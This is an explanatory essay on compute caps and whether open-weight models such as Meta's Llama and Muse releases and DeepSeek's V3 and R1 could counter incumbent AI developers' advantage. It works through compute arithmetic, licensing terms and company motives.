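# Open-weight AI models as a counterweight to incumbents under a compute cap

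## Compute caps, open-weight models and the argument that one offsets the other

A compute cap is a legal or agreed limit on the computation a developer may use to train any one artificial intelligence (AI) model. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds, anyone can download, run and modify. Caps come from the debate on AI safety, but they also affect competition. In recent years developers have overtaken one another largely by training bigger models. A cap prevents this, so the companies leading when it takes effect may stay ahead. One proposed remedy is to make open-weight models available at or near the capped level, so that newcomers can start from a system comparable to the leaders'.

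### Training compute and how to estimate it

Training exposes a model to a large body of data, mostly text, and adjusts its parameters a little at a time. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, define training compute as the total number of operations this process takes. The usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers with a decimal point. An Nvidia A100 chip running at its peak of 312 trillion operations per second performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week.

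For language models a shortcut gives a good estimate from two figures that developers often publish:

C = 6ND

C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens (words and word fragments) in the training text. Each token requires about two operations per parameter to pass through the network, a multiplication and an addition, and about four more to calculate how to adjust the parameters.

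Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. At six FLOP per parameter per token, training took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which matches the figure in Meta's technical report, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Meta used up to 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips. At the 400 trillion operations per second it achieved per chip, training on all of them would take about 67 days without interruption.

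The formula's result depends on which parameters are counted in "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only some of their parameters for any given token. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on training data, counts only the active ones. Trinity Large has 400 billion parameters but uses 13 billion at a time, so training it on 17 trillion tokens took about 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Counting all 400 billion would give a figure about thirty times as high. A model can therefore need a lot of storage and still fall well below a compute cap that would have blocked Llama 3.1 405B.

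### What a cap does to the order of developers

Training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research group Epoch AI. The largest run known to Epoch AI, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, thirteen times as much as Llama 3.1 405B. People who propose a cap want to stop this growth before it produces systems that nobody can control. In *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, Miotti (2023) argues that companies acknowledge the danger but cannot stop racing on their own. He proposes a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP for everyone until an international agency is confident that more powerful systems are safe.

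Compute appeals to regulators because it is practical to regulate. A developer knows roughly how much a run will need before it starts, and the owner of the data centre can confirm the amount without seeing the model. The chips also come from very few companies. But compute is a much less exact measure of danger. More compute tends to lower a model's prediction error, lower error tends to mean more capability, and more capability tends to mean more risk, but each link is loose. Heim and Koessler conclude that compute should serve as a filter, so that crossing a threshold triggers notification and testing, and the test results determine what happens next. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a commentary in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, adds that such thresholds protect start-ups, since only the richest developers reach them. That defence does not apply to a cap, because a cap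 forbids other developers to grow larger than the biggest ones, rather than just giving the biggest ones extra work.

A compute cap can entrench incumbents, the developers that already have the strongest models when the cap takes effect. Entrenchment here means a lasting advantage that rivals cannot remove by building better products. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) analysed 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, and attribute 80 to 90 percent of the leading models' performance to the amount of compute used. They infer that no company or country is likely to hold the lead without better access to compute than its rivals. If so, a rival with enough money could take the lead without a cap by buying more compute, but under a cap it could at best draw level.

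Incumbents would keep the other advantages of their lead under a cap. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) describes a loop in which compute produces better models, better models attract customers, and the revenue pays for more compute. A cap would stop incumbents from using more compute to build ever larger models, but they could still spend the revenue on data, research and the chips that serve customers. Corrigan (2025), in *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, identifies four chokepoints that established technology companies control: computing resources, data, models, and the channels through which products reach users. His main example is OpenAI, a highly successful newcomer that still needed an incumbent's data centres. By one estimate, answering the questions of ChatGPT's first users cost about $700,000 a day. In January 2023 OpenAI accepted $10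 billion in cash and cloud credits from Microsoft, and in return made Microsoft its exclusive cloud provider and promised it 75 percent of profits until Microsoft had recovered its investment.

Without a cap, the same loop lets the leaders keep training models that fewer and fewer others can match. A cap should be judged against that market, and may lead to less concentration, for reasons shown in the arithmetic below.

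### The counterweight argument

The strongest commercial models, including OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude, are closed, so outsiders can use them only through the developer's service or hosts that it licenses. With an open-weight model, the customer holds the parameters. Corrigan points out that a developer who starts from one can skip pretraining, the long and expensive first stage in which a model learns to predict text, and go straight to adapting it for a particular use. Meta published Llama 3.1 405B both as a base model, which has only been pretrained, and in a version with post-training, the further training that makes a model follow instructions and carry out tasks.

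If somebody published such a model at the level of the cap, every other developer would receive the product of the most expensive step for nothing. For this to offset the incumbents' advantage, six conditions have to hold:

1. Some developer outside the incumbents can train a model up to the cap.
2. That developer chooses to release the weights.
3. The law, or the agreement behind the cap, allows the release.
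4. Other companies and institutions can afford to run the model.
5. Equal weights give nearly equal systems once each developer has finished its own work on them.
6. The incumbents' advantage does not lie elsewhere, as in customers or chips.

These are matters of degree, and a condition that half holds leaves a weaker counterweight, not necessarily none.

The cost of training is probably not the main obstacle, at least for a cap near 2024 levels. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting the chips costs about $7 million for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP and $70 million for 10²⁶, which implies about $27 million for Llama 3.1 405B. They call their rental price optimistic, and the estimate excludes staff, failed attempts and experiments before the final run. Still, many companies and most governments could afford several times that amount. Chips may be harder to get than money. Epoch AI finds that much of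 the world's AI compute is still outside the top laboratories. But it also finds that Anthropic and OpenAI have been adding capacity faster than the world as a whole, and that the top laboratories may hold a much larger share within a few years.

A developer who gives a model away has to earn back its cost some other way, so it may be unwilling to release one openly. Allowing open release also conflicts with the purpose of the cap. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) note in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* that for some dangers, the harm depends on whether a model crosses a fixed level of ability, such as reliably helping a user to reproduce a software vulnerability. Once many developers can cross that level, holding back the leaders achieves little, and nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. So those who most want a cap have the strongest reason to oppose open-weight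 models as a remedy for the advantage a cap gives incumbents. This conflict is central to the proposal, and better engineering alone will not resolve it.

Running a model, known as inference, requires its own chips and memory. At two bytes per parameter, Llama 3.1 405B takes up about 810 gigabytes, while a standard server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of GPU memory. A user therefore needs two such servers or a compressed version of the model. Mixture-of-experts designs reduce the computation per token but not the memory, because any of the parameters may be needed for the next token.

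The market so far offers little evidence that open models can offset incumbents' other advantages. Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026) cites research from MIT and Georgia Tech showing that closed models take about 80 percent of usage and 96 percent of revenue, although open ones are often cheaper and increasingly comparable in performance. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) puts the difference in deployment cost at a factor of six. Brookings attributes the dominance of closed models to lock-in, because customers build their software around one provider's interface and leaving is expensive. When OpenAI changed the access points for its GPT-3.5 model, hundreds of applications faced costly migrations. Lock-in is surely part of the explanation, but the very best models were also closed when these figures were collected, and some customers will have paid for quality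 or for a service that somebody else keeps running. If open models drew level under a cap, the quality motive would disappear, but lock-in and the demand for a managed service would remain. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which favors AI as a shared resource, similarly treats open weights as necessary but insufficient, since the data, compute and documentation behind a model can all stay private.

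### Why a fixed ceiling favours followers

Suppose that the leader has reached the cap and that a follower can afford a tenth as much training compute. Suppose also that the follower's compute grows fourfold a year. After t years it has multiplied by 4ᵗ, and it reaches the cap when 4ᵗ = 10:

t = log 10 / log 4 ≈ 1.7 years

Without the cap, the leader's compute would also grow fourfold a year. After 1.7 years the follower would have as much compute as the leader started with, but the leader would by then have ten times that amount. Because both grow at the same rate, the ratio would still be ten to one after a decade, whereas under a cap the gap is temporary.

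The fourfold rate is an assumption, though it is in line with past growth. Heim and Koessler give about fourfold a year since 2010, Epoch AI gives 4.4-fold for the same period, and Epoch AI's 90 percent interval for leading language models since 2020 runs from four to six. But these rates describe developers whom investors funded to compete for the lead, and most of the growth came from spending. Epoch AI estimates that training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year, while the performance of AI chips per dollar has risen only 1.49-fold a year. If a follower's budget stays flat, its compute grows only as fast as chip performance per dollar. The table shows how much depends on the follower's growth rate.

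| Yearly growth of the follower's compute | Start at a tenth of the cap | Start at a hundredth |
|---|---|---|
| 1.49-fold (flat budget, better chips) | 5.8 years | 11.5 years |
| 2.5-fold | 2.5 years | 5.0 years |
| 4-fold (the assumption above) | 1.7 years | 3.3 years |
| 5-fold | 1.4 years | 2.9 years |

A cap could raise or lower the rate. Chips that incumbents no longer need for giant training runs might become cheaper to rent, or the incumbents might keep them all for inference. Investors may be less willing to fund a developer that can only match the leader than one that could overtake it. The level of the cap also affects how soon the follower catches up. If the cap is ten times the leader's current level and both grow fourfold a year, the leader reaches it in 1.7 years and the follower in 3.3, and the gap does not narrow until the leader stops.

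There is an argument that followers will catch up even without a cap. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, start from the diminishing returns to compute. In the formula they use, a model's pretraining loss, which measures how badly it predicts unseen text, is

L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

This gives a loss of about 1.82 for Llama 3.1 405B's training compute and about 1.87 for a tenth of that compute. The paper compares a developer whose spending grows exponentially with one that has a fixed budget of $1,000, where both benefit from better chips and algorithms. The gap in loss widens at first, then shrinks towards zero because both approach the same floor of 1.7.

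In a later paper, Fogelson and colleagues, a group that includes all three earlier authors, show how much this result depends on the measure. They prove that the gap vanishes in the long run on any score with an upper limit, such as the percentage of questions answered correctly. On a score without a limit, such as the length of the tasks that a model can complete, the leader may stay ahead permanently. Under their conditions, the gap closes on such a score only if the score grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, which is very slow. Chess has both kinds of measure. The best engines keep getting stronger, but any cheap phone can already beat the world champion, so a person who only wants to beat humans gains nothing from a larger computer.

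A compute cap makes much of this dispute unnecessary. Two developers who train with the same methods, data and number of operations should end up with about the same model, whichever score is used to compare them. This helps the counterweight argument, which no longer has to assume that the abilities that matter are the ones with a limit.

### A cap on operations is not a cap on capability

The arithmetic fails where it assumes that developers use the same methods. A training run's results depend on the number of operations and on how well the developer uses them, and researchers often multiply the two to get "effective compute". A cap limits only the number of operations. Gundlach and colleagues use an estimate that better algorithms multiply effective compute by 2.8 each year. At that rate, a leader that kept each improvement secret for a year would maintain a 2.8-fold advantage in effective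 compute over a follower at the same cap. Improvements that spread help both leaders and followers. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) distinguishes an access effect, in which more developers can reach a given level of capability, from a performance effect, in which those already there move further ahead.

To measure such private advantages, Mertens and colleagues compared each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning across many subjects, with its training compute, release date and developer. They attributed to "secret sauce" any differences between developers that compute and release date did not explain. Measured against small developers, DeepSeek used its compute 2.3 times as efficiently and Microsoft about 60 times. Two models from the same company could differ in efficiency by a factor of more than 40. These differences are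 compatible with the finding that compute explains 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier, because the compute behind the top model grew almost 5,000-fold in the period they studied, far more than a factor of 60. Under a cap, that growth stops but the differences in method remain.

The factor of 60 does not predict an incumbent's lead under a cap. It comes from one benchmark, for which developers can prepare their models, and the largest efficiency gains were in smaller models. The developer effect also includes the effects of good data and of using stronger models as teachers. Rivals can copy some of this, for example by distillation, which is training a model on a stronger model's outputs.

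A cap might also slow the discovery of better methods. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed well-known improvements one at a time from a small language model and found that most of them saved less than half the compute. The big historical gains came from changes that save more compute at larger scale. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed 7.9 times less compute than its predecessor to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. If most progress is of this kind, an end to scaling would remove a good part of it, for leaders as well as followers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme version, in which better algorithms increase capability only while there is enough training compute to exploit them.

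That would be good news for followers, but the evidence is thin. The experiments used models of at most 29 million parameters, and the estimates for large models are extrapolations. A new method that works especially well at the scale of the cap would still deliver its full benefit there. A cap on each model also doesn't limit how many models a company can train, so a company with many chips can run thousands of trials below the cap in search of a better recipe, which a company with few chips cannot do.

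Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after pretraining can be worth as much as five to twenty times more training compute. They advise counting only pretraining compute toward regulatory thresholds, partly because later stages usually added only about 1 percent to the total in the models they had seen by 2024. A cap that followed the same rule would also not limit the compute used in those later stages.

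Other developers can run and adapt an open-weight model, but the published weights do not include the training data or the training method. If the best open-weight developer's methods are a year behind the incumbents', developers who build on its model also start about a year behind, even if its model and the incumbents' were trained with the same amount of compute.

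## Meta's Llama: free models that depended on one company's strategy

Open-weight models can offset the incumbents' lead under a cap only if a developer with a model at the incumbents' level decides to publish it. Meta did this for two years with its Llama language models. It then kept its next flagship closed, and has since gone back to publishing some models, though not its best. These changes show what a company has to believe before it gives away a model that cost tens of millions of dollars to make.

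### From the first LLaMA to Behemoth

Meta announced the first LLaMA in February 2023. The largest version had 65 billion parameters, and Meta offered the weights only to researchers who applied for them and agreed not to use them commercially. Within about a week, someone leaked them on a public forum. The model scored 63.4 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. OpenAI's GPT-4, released less than three weeks after LLaMA, scored 86.4 percent. Llama 2 followed in July 2023 under a licence that allowed commercial use, and scored 68.9 percent.

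In July 2024, Llama 3.1 405B nearly closed the gap with closed models on MMLU, scoring 87.3 percent against 89.9 percent for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the best closed models of the time. Open weights had reached GPT-4's level on this test sixteen months after GPT-4's release. However, strong models get similar scores near the top of MMLU, and the difference was larger on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, where Meta reported 51.1 percent for Llama and 59.4 percent for Claude. Still, anyone could now download a model comparable to the ones OpenAI and Anthropic were selling.

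Llama never came that close again. In April 2025 Meta published two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, each with 17 billion active parameters. Maverick, the stronger of the two, scored 69.8 percent on GPQA's most carefully checked questions, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, released eleven days earlier, scored 84. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) describes the reaction to the Llama family as "middling" among users and in independent rankings.

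Maverick's training run was also much smaller than that of Llama 3.1 405B. With 22 trillion training tokens, the 6ND formula gives about 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a seventeenth as much. Meta had put far more compute into a third model, Behemoth, which had 288 billion active parameters and served as a teacher for Maverick. If Meta trained it on 30 trillion tokens, roughly the size of the data set it described, Behemoth took about 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Meta released models distilled from Behemoth, but it only previewed Behemoth itself, the model that would have tested a compute cap. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) mentions reports that the company discussed abandoning Behemoth in favour of a closed model.

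### Who could use Llama

From Llama 2 onwards, the licence required companies to ask Meta for permission, which Meta could refuse, if their products had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out. That covered Google, Apple and ByteDance, which compete with Meta for people's attention. It probably didn't cover OpenAI, which reported about 200 million weekly users in August 2024, and it certainly didn't cover Anthropic.

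The licences for Llama 2 and Llama 3 also contained a clause that mattered more to AI developers. It prohibited using the models' outputs to improve any other language model, which ruled out distillation by competitors. Meta lifted the ban with Llama 3.1, but required anyone who distributed a model trained this way to put "Llama" at the start of its name. By then, the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open-source software, had already objected that Llama 2 was not open source because Meta restricted its use, according to Entrepreneur's *Mark Zuckerberg Says Apple's 'Constrained' Platform Is the 'Major Reason' He's Pushing for Open Source AI*.

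These terms did little to weaken Llama as a counterweight. A start-up could build on the 405B model for free, and the companies above the user limit could afford to train their own. But Meta alone set the terms, and it could change them with each release.

### Why a company gives a model away

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, gave his reasons for releasing Llama openly in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, an essay published alongside Llama 3.1. He argued that customers could keep their data private and avoid dependence on one supplier, and that a model would be safer if many outsiders examined it. His reasons concerning Meta itself are more useful for predicting its behaviour. Apple's rules for the iPhone had limited what Meta could build, and he did not want a competitor to have similar control over the AI in Meta's products. If other developers adopted Llama, they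 would write tools and tune chips for it, and Meta would benefit from their work. He expected AI to remain so competitive that publishing any one model would give away little advantage over the next best model. Meta also did not sell access to its models, so publishing them cost it no revenue.

The last reason rests on the economics of complements, which are products that people use together, so that a lower price for one raises demand for the other. In 2002 the programmer Joel Spolsky argued that this is why companies try to turn the complements of their products into cheap commodities. Suppose a shop would pay $100 a month for an automated assistant in a messaging app. The assistant needs both the app and a language model. If the model costs $40, the app's owner can charge at most $60. If many hosts offer a free model and competition brings their price down to $5, the owner can charge up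 to $95.

Meta earns most of its money from advertising in its apps, so cheap models make its main business more valuable. They also reduce what OpenAI and Anthropic can charge for their own models. A company can therefore have a sound commercial reason to publish a model that was expensive to develop, but only as long as it doesn't sell models itself.

### The turn to closed models

In July 2025, Zuckerberg wrote in an essay on "personal superintelligence" that Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced. Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful about what we choose to open-source'*, took this as a sign that the company might scale back its open releases. Meta had just spent $14.3 billion on a stake in the data company Scale AI and put Scale's head, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs. The unit rebuilt Meta's models from scratch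 over nine months. Meta released the first, Muse Spark, in April 2026 as a closed model, a break with Llama (The Next Web, *Meta's Muse Spark is here*, 2026).

Meta kept Muse Spark closed partly for safety reasons. According to Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, the model reached the company's "high risk" level for chemical and biological weapons before safeguards were added. Meta could not rule out that an unprotected version would contribute substantially to an attack, partly because the model did far better than human experts at troubleshooting laboratory work. Meta lowered the rating to "moderate or lower" after adding safeguards. It gave the same rating to the risks from cyberattacks and loss of control.

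The safeguards depended on Meta running the model. Meta had trained Muse Spark to refuse dangerous requests, but it also detected and deterred people who kept trying, and monitored users' activity over long periods. Meta can't monitor someone who has downloaded the weights, and who can also fine-tune the model (train it further on their own examples) to stop it refusing. Meta left malicious fine-tuning out of the assessment because it assumed users would not have the weights, so the lower rating doesn't apply to an open release. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* (Chavez, 2026) quotes Wang's conclusion that Muse Spark "in its current form is not suitable for open sourcing".

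One set of results in the report weakens this case. Meta tested Muse Spark and three unnamed open models on the hardest steps in carrying out an attack. The best open model scored 56.3 on the biological tests, against 50 for Muse Spark, and the two tied at 92 on the practical execution of an attack. Muse Spark led on the chemical tests, by 66.7 to 53.3. If these tests measure the danger well, someone planning a biological attack could already download a model about as useful as Muse Spark, and withholding its weights prevented less harm than its "high risk" rating suggests.

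Meta also had commercial reasons to keep its best models closed. It now offers its models to outside developers through the Meta Model API, and in August 2026 it launched a coding agent that competes with products from Anthropic and OpenAI. In *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay from the same month, Zuckerberg promises free versions for billions of people, but also an auction in which users can pay for more computing power. Once a company sells access to its models, every free copy is a possible lost sale. Nobody outside Meta can tell how much of the decision was about safety and how much about money, but both reasons grew stronger as the models improved.

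Many organisations had relied on the earlier policy. Chavez draws on an index of government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China, in which 23 language-model projects build on someone else's open-weight model. Some use several, making 36 uses in total, and Llama accounts for 14 of them, more than any other family. Saudi Arabia's ALLaM, Greece's Krikri and the Chilean project Latam-GPT started from Llama. These projects keep the weights they already have but lose the next version, which matters a great deal while the best models keep improving.

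Other developers kept releasing open models after Meta withdrew. Lambert (2026) observed in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* that, for the year to February 2026, every open model people compared with the leaders had come from China, whereas previously it was almost always a Llama. He put the lag behind the best closed models at about six months and saw no sign of it growing. So one company's retreat does not by itself defeat the counterweight argument, as long as other developers have their own motives to publish. But those motives can change too. Epoch AI notes that Alibaba has leaned towards closed releases, while Baidu opened its ERNIE 4.5 model, citing the success of its open rival DeepSeek.

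### What Meta has published since

Meta returned to open release in August 2026 with Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that can run on a personal computer. Meta released it under Apache 2.0, a standard licence that allows almost any use. On the same day, Zuckerberg warned against letting a few companies or governments control advanced AI, as Chan (2026) reported in *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI*. He also defended distillation, on the principle that people may learn from anything they can observe.

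In October, Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announced a much larger release, the weights of a model with 816 billion parameters, of which 42 billion are active at a time. Riley's *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work* (2026) explains that Meta started from Muse Spark 1.2, a closed model it had launched in August, and added safety training because the open model would run without the protections of Meta's own services. In Meta's comparison, the open model beat every listed rival at choosing and using software tools, but three Chinese open models did better on a coding test.

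Muse Spark Open would need about 150 trillion training tokens to match the pretraining compute of Llama 3.1 405B, nearly ten times as many as Meta used for that model in 2024. It probably used less compute than Llama 3.1 405B, so a cap set at that model's level might well allow it.

The release is hard to reconcile with April's safety argument. Six months after Wang had called Muse Spark unsuitable, Meta published a more capable successor, reporting that it had met the company's thresholds for release and promising a full evaluation later. In July, the *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) had found that the intermediate version was also "high risk" before safeguards. The extra training must now provide the protection that refusals and monitoring had provided together, on a model that any user can retrain. Meta may have found a way to make that protection survive retraining, or the strength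 of the Chinese models may have persuaded the company that holding back achieved little.

The models Meta publishes consistently lag behind those it keeps closed. In September it released Muse Spark 1.3, its best model at the time. *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Meta had not decided whether to publish the model's weights, though it still planned to publish those of version 1.2. By the time it published the 1.2 weights, Meta had also launched Muse Wonder, a more advanced model that it intends to keep closed. Wang said that Meta generally does not open its most advanced technology, for reasons of security and performance (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*).

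The new licence also suits a company that sells models. Developers may adapt Muse Spark Open or build it into their own software without a fee, though the licence forbids military use and use in critical infrastructure. Riley reports that any company selling the model as a hosted service needs a separate agreement with Meta once its revenue passes $20 million a year. This limit affects most large hosts, whereas Llama's limit of 700 million users affected only a handful of very large companies. Few customers can run a model of 816 billion parameters on their own machines, so Meta can set terms for the companies through which most people will use it.

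### When a free model protects an incumbent

An open release may also be a way to keep newcomers out. On 1 October 2022 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, emailed his board about a plan to release a language model roughly as capable as GPT-3 that could run on consumer hardware. He wanted to do it before Stability AI, a start-up known for open image models, or somebody else did. He expected this to discourage others from publishing models of similar power, and added that it "makes it harder for new efforts to get funded". The email came to light in the lawsuit *Musk v. Altman*, and Willison (2026) published the passage.

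GPT-3 was more than two years old, and OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 that summer. OpenAI planned to give away a model at the old level of capability and keep selling access to the new level. A start-up hoping to earn its first revenue at the old level would then have to compete with a free product, and investors would have good reason not to fund it. The only remaining rivals would be companies that could afford to start at the new level.

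The email shows how one incumbent reasoned, but OpenAI did not carry out the plan, so we can't tell whether it would have worked. OpenAI released its next open-weight language models in August 2025. Other companies' releases since then have not stopped newcomers from publishing. Lambert describes the market for open models as far more crowded than the one for closed models. But he finds that only the most successful open models are adopted, and he expects many small and medium-sized developers to move into niches or find another business. This is closer to what Altman predicted.

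Under a cap, the danger is greatest when an incumbent's free model falls somewhat short of the capped level, because it may discourage anyone else from training a better one up to the limit and publishing it. If the incumbent publishes a model trained up to the cap, this problem disappears, since newcomers no longer need to train their own.

### Would a fixed cap make release more likely?

No government has yet imposed a fixed cap, so whether companies would keep publishing models under one has to be inferred from their motives. The most important change is that a published model would keep its value for longer. At the yearly rates given earlier, fivefold for training compute and 2.8-fold for algorithms, the leaders' effective compute grows 14-fold each year relative to a model already published. With compute fixed, it would grow only 2.8-fold. This would be excellent for newcomers, because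 one release at the cap could serve them for years, and they would not depend on a company continuing to publish. But the company would give up more by publishing, because its competitors could also use the model for longer.

A cap would undermine one of Zuckerberg's reasons from 2024, that Meta could publish a model without giving away much because better ones would soon follow. Meta follows the same pattern in 2026, publishing a model after it has a stronger one to sell. Under a cap, stronger models would arrive more slowly, and only through better methods. A developer with one of the few models at the limit would have strong reason to keep it private, because nobody could surpass it by spending more. The developer would also have reason to guard its methods, which would be its main remaining advantage, and published weights make it easier for rivals to study a model's design and distil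 it.

A cap might lead to more openness because followers would catch up with the leader. At the growth rate assumed earlier, a developer that starts with a tenth of the leader's compute reaches the cap in less than two years. Once several companies sell nearly identical models, competition pushes the price towards the cost of running them, and keeping weights secret earns little. A company that makes its money elsewhere, as Meta did in 2024, would then lose almost nothing by publishing its weights and could still hurt companies that depend on selling models. Baidu's reversal on openness after DeepSeek suggests that one good free model can have this effect even without a cap.

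Only one developer has to publish its model. Suppose each developer at the cap has a 10 percent chance of doing so in a given year. With three such developers, the chance that at least one publishes that year is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 percent. With ten, it is about 65 percent. These figures are probably too high because they treat the decisions as independent, while a law against release or a frightening accident would affect all the developers at once.

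Over time, developers who do not need to earn the money back can also enter. If chips keep improving at their past rate, the estimated cost of a training run the size of Llama 3.1 405B's would fall from $27 million to below $4 million after five years. Some universities could pay that, and governments already tend to release the models they fund. Of the 50 national language-model projects that Chavez counts, 43 have released their weights in some form or have promised to. None of them yet competes with the leading companies, but a fixed cap would stop those companies' training runs from growing further out of reach.

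Developers therefore seem least likely to release models at the limit just after a cap takes effect, when only the incumbents have them, and more likely to as others catch up. People would have open models at the limit from the start if the cap were set at or below the level of models they had already downloaded, and if the agreement behind it let them keep those models. If the cap is higher, access in the first years would depend on a company in Meta's position choosing to release its models, and Meta no longer releases its best ones.

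## DeepSeek: catching up with a tenth of the compute

If the incumbents keep their best models closed, the counterweight has to come from another developer that can train up to the cap. The Chinese company DeepSeek is the best evidence that an outsider can do this. Around the start of 2025 it published two models that came close to OpenAI's best, probably with about a tenth of the training compute. Whether others could repeat this under a cap depends on how much of DeepSeek's success came from its own inventions and how much came from the leaders' ideas and outputs.

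### V3 and R1

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the model has 671 billion parameters, uses 37 billion of them for each token, and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The 6ND formula gives a training compute of about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a tenth of what Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. Yet V3 scored 59.1 percent on the science test GPQA, compared with 51.1 percent for Llama.

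V3 is a mixture-of-experts model. Most of its layers contain 257 small networks called experts. One processes every token, and the model picks eight of the others for each token. Without correction, such a model tends to send most tokens to a few experts, and the rest learn little. During training, DeepSeek counted how many tokens each expert received, and after each step it made overloaded experts slightly less likely to be picked and underused ones slightly more likely.

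DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. The model's experts sit on different chips, so data has to travel between chips constantly. Epoch AI calculated that without special measures this traffic could have taken longer than the whole 55-day run. DeepSeek made the chips calculate while sending data, and did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which take up half the space of the usual 16-bit ones. Even so, the chips reached only about 23 percent of their theoretical speed.

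Only some of these savings would help a developer that had reached the compute cap. Using only a few experts per token reduces the number of operations needed for a given level of ability, so it yields a better model within the same limit. Eight-bit arithmetic and faster communication make each operation cheaper but don't reduce the number of operations. They help a poorer developer afford a training run as large as the cap allows, but they don't make the resulting model better.

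R1 followed on 20 January 2025. It works through a problem at length before answering, as OpenAI's o1 does, which OpenAI had previewed four months earlier. DeepSeek made it from V3's base model, mainly by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries problems and training strengthens whatever led to success. As the paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains, the model wrote 16 answers to each question, and a program checked which were correct. Training then weighted each answer by how far its reward lay above or below the group's average:

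weight = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct, and a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct answer gets a weight of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are wrong, the model learns nothing from the question, so the method needs a base model strong enough to sometimes answer hard questions correctly. With V3 as the base, the method raised accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. The resulting model's output mixed Chinese and English and was hard to read. For the final R1, DeepSeek started again with some readable examples and added several more training stages.

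On AIME, R1 scored 79.8 percent and o1 79.2. R1 did worse on GPQA (71.5 against 75.7) and much worse at recalling facts on SimpleQA (30.1 against 47). o1 also did better on independent tests. In *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, neither R1 nor an improved version from May 2025 matched o1 on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, find that the May version did close the initial gap on a combined score from popular benchmarks, but add that nobody used the original R1 for economically valuable work. R1 was strongest on tasks where a program can check the answer, which are also the tasks its training could reward.

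The "tenth of the compute" figure is also rough. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and, speculatively, that o1 took 4 × 10²⁵, assuming OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and added little compute afterwards. But Epoch AI's range for GPT-4o is 1 to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so o1 may have taken anywhere from about 2.5 to 12.5 times as much compute as R1, or somewhat more if o1's later training used a lot.

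### What the $6 million left out

The most quoted number about DeepSeek is the $5.576 million cost of training V3. DeepSeek calculated it by multiplying 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour. The figure is plausible for a model of this design, although some commentators suspected the company of hiding costs. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applies standard scaling formulas to V3 and arrives at about 2.5 million chip-hours. DeepSeek later said that turning V3's base model into R1 cost $294,000, less than a third of what Epoch AI had guessed.

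According to the V3 report, the figure excludes earlier research and experiments on designs, algorithms and data. It also leaves out salaries. DeepSeek has not published its research spending, but other companies' accounts allow a rough estimate. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compared three developers' total spending on research compute with the cost of the runs that produced their released models. These final runs made up 9.6 percent of the total at OpenAI, 12.3 percent at the Chinese developer Z.ai and 22.6 percent at its rival MiniMax. If DeepSeek's share was in the same range, the computing behind V3 and R1 cost between $26 million and $61 million.

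That is still small compared with OpenAI's $5 billion in 2024. But a newcomer that could pay only for the final run would not have produced V3, because it would not have known which design to train.

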